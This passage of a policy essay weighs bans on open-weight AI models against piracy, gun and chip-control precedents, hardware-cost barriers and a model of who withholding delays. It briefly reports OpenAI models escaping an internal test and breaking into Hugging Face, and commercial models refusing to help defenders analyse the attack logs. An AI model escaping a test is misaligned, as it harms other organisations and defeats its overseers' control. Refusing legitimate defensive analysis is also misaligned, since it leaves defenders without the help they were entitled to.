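The British piracy studies suggest that governments should act against several hosts at once, since blocking a single site mostly sent its users to other sites. Removing a model from Hugging Face alone might just send people to ModelScope.

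### Would a ban stop only law-abiding users?

MacCarthy thinks banning open-weight models as a class would be "a terrible idea", but wants the government to test them and ban any that fail. MacCarthy quotes the usual objection from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI. Peng says published weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers".

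MacCarthy compares this argument to the old slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people ignore the law. Most people would get a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. The model might still circulate illegally, but ordinary businesses would find it as unattractive as other black-market goods.

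The two sides are mostly talking about different users. A company with lawyers would comply with a ban, and a teenager who wanted to try hacking might give up if the model disappeared from the usual sites. Peng's "only" is therefore too strong. But a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group with its own machines would keep its copy. After the sanctions on Tornado Cash, deposits fell by about three-quarters, but the North Korean hackers whom the government most wanted to stop had little new reason to leave. A ban on a model could likewise prevent most of its use without preventing most of the harm.

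MacCarthy concedes that the real enforcement problem is companies and data centres outside American jurisdiction, and proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. The US government could also require safety tests for models sold in the American market. That would not influence someone who gives a model away and wants nothing in return, but it might influence Moonshot, which has been seeking a share of American platforms' revenue from K3.

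A ban also burdens lawful users. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that export controls on open models would force developers to identify the people who download them, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Restrictions can also push customers toward other models. After the Commerce Department's brief order against Anthropic, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. The American contractor Palantir urged customers to use open weights so that they could "control their fate". These advertisements show what sellers thought customers feared, but not how many customers switched.

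SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, like companies that profit from open models, opposes a general ban on them, although it keeps its own leading models closed and competes with open ones. Banning only models that fail a test is easier to defend than a general ban, and would be much more effective if the test came before publication.

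### "Act on the few large suppliers"

Pressure on Polymer80 probably helped reduce the supply of ghost guns because that company made so many of the kits. The supply of leading AI models looks just as concentrated. Few organisations have the money, staff and computing power to train one, so a government could easily contact them all.

But stopping most suppliers would limit access to gun kits much more than access to model weights. If ten companies each sold 10,000 gun kits a year and nine closed, the tenth would need more machines and workers to replace the other 90,000 kits, so buyers would face at least a temporary shortage. With ten developers that each publish a model of about the same quality, everyone who wants a copy could still download the tenth model if the other nine developers stopped.

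Cutting off some suppliers of model weights helps only to the extent that the models still available are worse. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is less than three months behind the best Chinese one, though the gap could grow if the remaining developers made slower progress.

Neither the United States nor China can regulate all the leading developers alone. An agreement between the two would cover most of them, and compliance would be easier to check because there are few companies. The ozone treaty worked partly because producers could sell a replacement for the banned chemicals. Developers would need a comparable reason to give up the users and attention they gain by publishing model weights.

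### "Control the hardware"

AI chips are a better control point than files. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and makers can't meet demand. The largest data centres are also hard to replace quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

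Smuggling has weakened controls on chips, as it did those on CFCs. Stewart (2026), in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Developers can also learn to work with less computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to more efficient algorithms and model designs, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which produced competitive open models despite limits on its computing power. Drug producers similarly responded to precursor controls by changing their recipes.

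Controlling hardware also hinders training more than use. A shortage of chips can delay the next model, but running a published model takes far less equipment than training it did. Someone who cannot afford that equipment can rent it for a few hours, unless the cloud firm checks what its customers are doing.

### How long might a hardware barrier last?

Suppose that running a model like K3 takes $280,000 of equipment, roughly the minimum reported at its release, and that a hobbyist or small-time criminal can spend $2,800. The cost has to fall 100-fold before that person can run an equally capable model at home. If the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the barrier lasts

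ln(100) ÷ ln(f) years.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

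Other measures show costs falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with the models' test scores, and found that the price of a given level of quality roughly halved each year. Hardware alone has become about 30% cheaper each year, according to Stanford figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

| Assumed fall in cost | Yearly factor | Time to fall 100-fold |
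|---|---:|---:|
| Epoch AI, newly reached scores | 75 | 13 months |
| Epoch AI, average | 13 | 22 months |
| Epoch AI, two years later | 4.7 | 3 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1 | 6 years |
| Hardware prices alone | 1.4 | 13 years |

At the average rate, the barrier would last a little under two years. If the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, it would last about 16 months. Roodman and Bye's figures are more suitable here than Zhu's, because a criminal can choose the cheapest model that will do the job, while Zhu's index reflects prices across the market.

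A higher starting cost would not add much time. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for K3, which would cost $1.6 million at an assumed $25,000 each. That is almost six times the first figure, but at the average rate it would add only about eight months.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The cost of owning the equipment falls as fast as the price of using a model. It may fall more slowly, because a company can divide one machine's cost among thousands of customers, while a hobbyist has to buy the whole machine.
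- Developers go on publishing smaller and better models. K3 itself will always be a very large file. If nobody published a smaller equivalent, the barrier would fall only as fast as hardware prices, though somebody could try to train a smaller model on K3's outputs.
- Test scores are a fair guide to dangerous ability. K3 did well at office work when it was still far behind at hacking, so small models may take longer to catch up in the skills that matter most.
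- Each task takes the same amount of computing. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text as they reason. An attack on a computer network is a long task, so this could preserve more of the barrier.

A more direct comparison supports the short end of the range. In a review of its 2025 work, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several general tests. One to two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for general ability, but a much less certain one for hacking or biology.

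A delay of that length could be useful. The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers also had only a temporary effect, but it probably prevented many hospital admissions. For AI, the benefit would depend on how defenders used the time.

### The case for rules built into chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting weights may move the risk to where the authorities can see less of it. If people have no supervised way to use advanced AI, some will turn to unofficial copies, foreign providers or smuggled chips.

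A ban on open models would be a heavy burden on poorer countries. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the processors that AI needs. A government or university elsewhere can send its data to a foreign company or download a smaller open model and adapt it on its own machines, but a ban would remove the second option.

Gomes's evidence shows that people evade controls, but not that evasion cancels the controls' effect. It includes an American prosecution of a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Office workers who use forbidden chatbots are a poor guide to how someone planning an attack would behave. The wider research on crime suggests that displacement is usually incomplete, so a restriction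 could lead some users to hide their activity and still reduce the total risk.

Gomes would put security processors into new AI chips to show how people use the chips, rather than restrict files. Under the first three rules, chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size, the most capable models would run only on approved machines with protection against copying, and each chip would have to check in periodically with an authority or lose some of its capability. An international body somewhat like the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, would oversee the system.

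This would take years to have much effect. Old chips would keep working without the new features, and manufacturers would have to agree to add them or be required to by law. Existing secure computing systems mostly run on general-purpose processors, which are about 12 times slower at this work than graphics processors. The first rule would also miss the least demanding kind of misuse, removing a model's safeguards, because it takes too little computing to register as a large training run.

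The second rule is hard to reconcile with open publication. Gomes says the rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but if a model can run only on approved machines, not everyone can download and use it. For the most capable models, the proposal seems closer to another form of restriction than to an alternative to restriction.

### Where the comparison with guns breaks down

A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, far more than a gun. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on phones with no signal and a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for the Māori language. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and naturally picks attractive cases, but a commercial service would not easily replace either of these. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national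 economies in the long run, though they found no comparable figure for open-weight models.

Models are also useful for defence in a way that guns are not. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused to help because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines (SiliconANGLE, *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker*, 2026). If a model helps somebody repair a widely used program, everyone who installs the repair is safer, whereas a homeowner's gun does not protect a whole city.

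However, this is a better argument for giving defenders access than for publishing weights to everyone. A company could keep a vetted model ready on its own servers, or a provider could relax its safeguards for identified emergency teams. These arrangements would leave out small organisations that nobody had thought to approve in advance.

A third difference is that one copy of a model can serve many people at once. Police who seize a ghost gun take it away from one user. Someone running an uncensored model on a single server could sell access to thousands of people who lack the equipment and skill to run it. That weakens the hardware barrier, because only the seller has to overcome it. It also gives investigators more to trace, since such a service needs customers, payments and a steady supply of computing power.

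The harm from another release is also much less certain than the harm from another gun. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The test did not show that the instructions would work, or that they added anything to what a determined person could find elsewhere. A ban needs evidence on both points, preferably from experts who compare people using the model with people using only older sources.

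### Who would withholding a model delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this uncertainty mathematically. When a developer withholds a model, capable attackers and ordinary defenders both look for a substitute. Either group might find a foreign model or train its own, and attackers might also steal one. If attackers find a substitute sooner, withholding can leave defenders at a disadvantage.

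In the model, each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute at any moment, which gives this probability of having one after t years:

1 − e^(−λt)

A larger λ means a faster search. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 for capable attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year of withholding, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Immediate publication would give everyone in both groups access, including the 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders who would otherwise still lack a substitute after a year. If the model were equally useful to both groups, defenders would gain more.

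That is not enough to justify publication. Casual attackers would gain almost the full benefit of the model, because they have little chance of finding a substitute. A model may also help attackers more than defenders, and nobody can recall it if publishing proves to be a mistake. Commey therefore compares the benefits and harms over time of four policies: keeping control, giving selected defenders a head start before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with almost none.

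With the illustrative values, a head start of 1.72 years was best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. That length is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it is not a recommendation. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%.

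These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges, continued control won 32.3% of the time, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4%. In the main calculations, Commey also assumes that openness brings larger everyday benefits. Reducing that advantage made continued control win more often.

The most doubtful assumption is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. Both may be waiting for the same Chinese release, which would reach them on the same day. Withholding weights would then delay both groups by a similar amount, and the outcome would depend mainly on which group could put the Chinese model to use faster.

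The model is most helpful on the length of a head start. Selected defenders have to finish their protective work before attackers find a substitute and before publication. With Commey's values, which are invented, a one-year head start gives a representative defender about a 70% chance of finishing in time, and three months gives about 42%. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after offering K3 online. A head start of that length would give about a 7% chance, and even that is too high for K3, because its early access was also open to attackers. A developer that promises defenders time to prepare should be able to say what the defenders will finish in that time.

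### What follows for ordinary open-source software?

Most open-source software is as easy to copy as model weights, but it lacks their two main control points, which are a short list of suppliers for a government to approach and scarce equipment for it to license. A program that one volunteer wrote in a few weekends may be useful to attackers, and it will run on a cheap laptop.

The case for controlling weights therefore does not extend to source code in general. The encryption rules, the closest precedent, left lasting weaknesses in lawful products, and motivated users got strong encryption anyway. Restricting software that runs AI models, such as the program that let people run LLaMA on laptops, would also hinder people who run harmless models.

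Identity checks on downloads would be especially damaging. Programmers assemble software from hundreds of open-source components, which their tools often fetch automatically, so there may be no one to check. The volunteers who publish the components are unpaid and would have little reason to run the checks. A carelessly worded AI law could affect many of them, since GitHub already had nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, according to Özcan and colleagues.

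Lawmakers can avoid much of this damage if they define restricted models by their tested abilities and exclude the code used to train, study or run them. For ordinary software, they can act against people who use it in an attack or sell it as a criminal service, and ask hosts to remove projects that support an attack in progress. GitHub already removes such projects without checking the identity of everyone who downloads a file.
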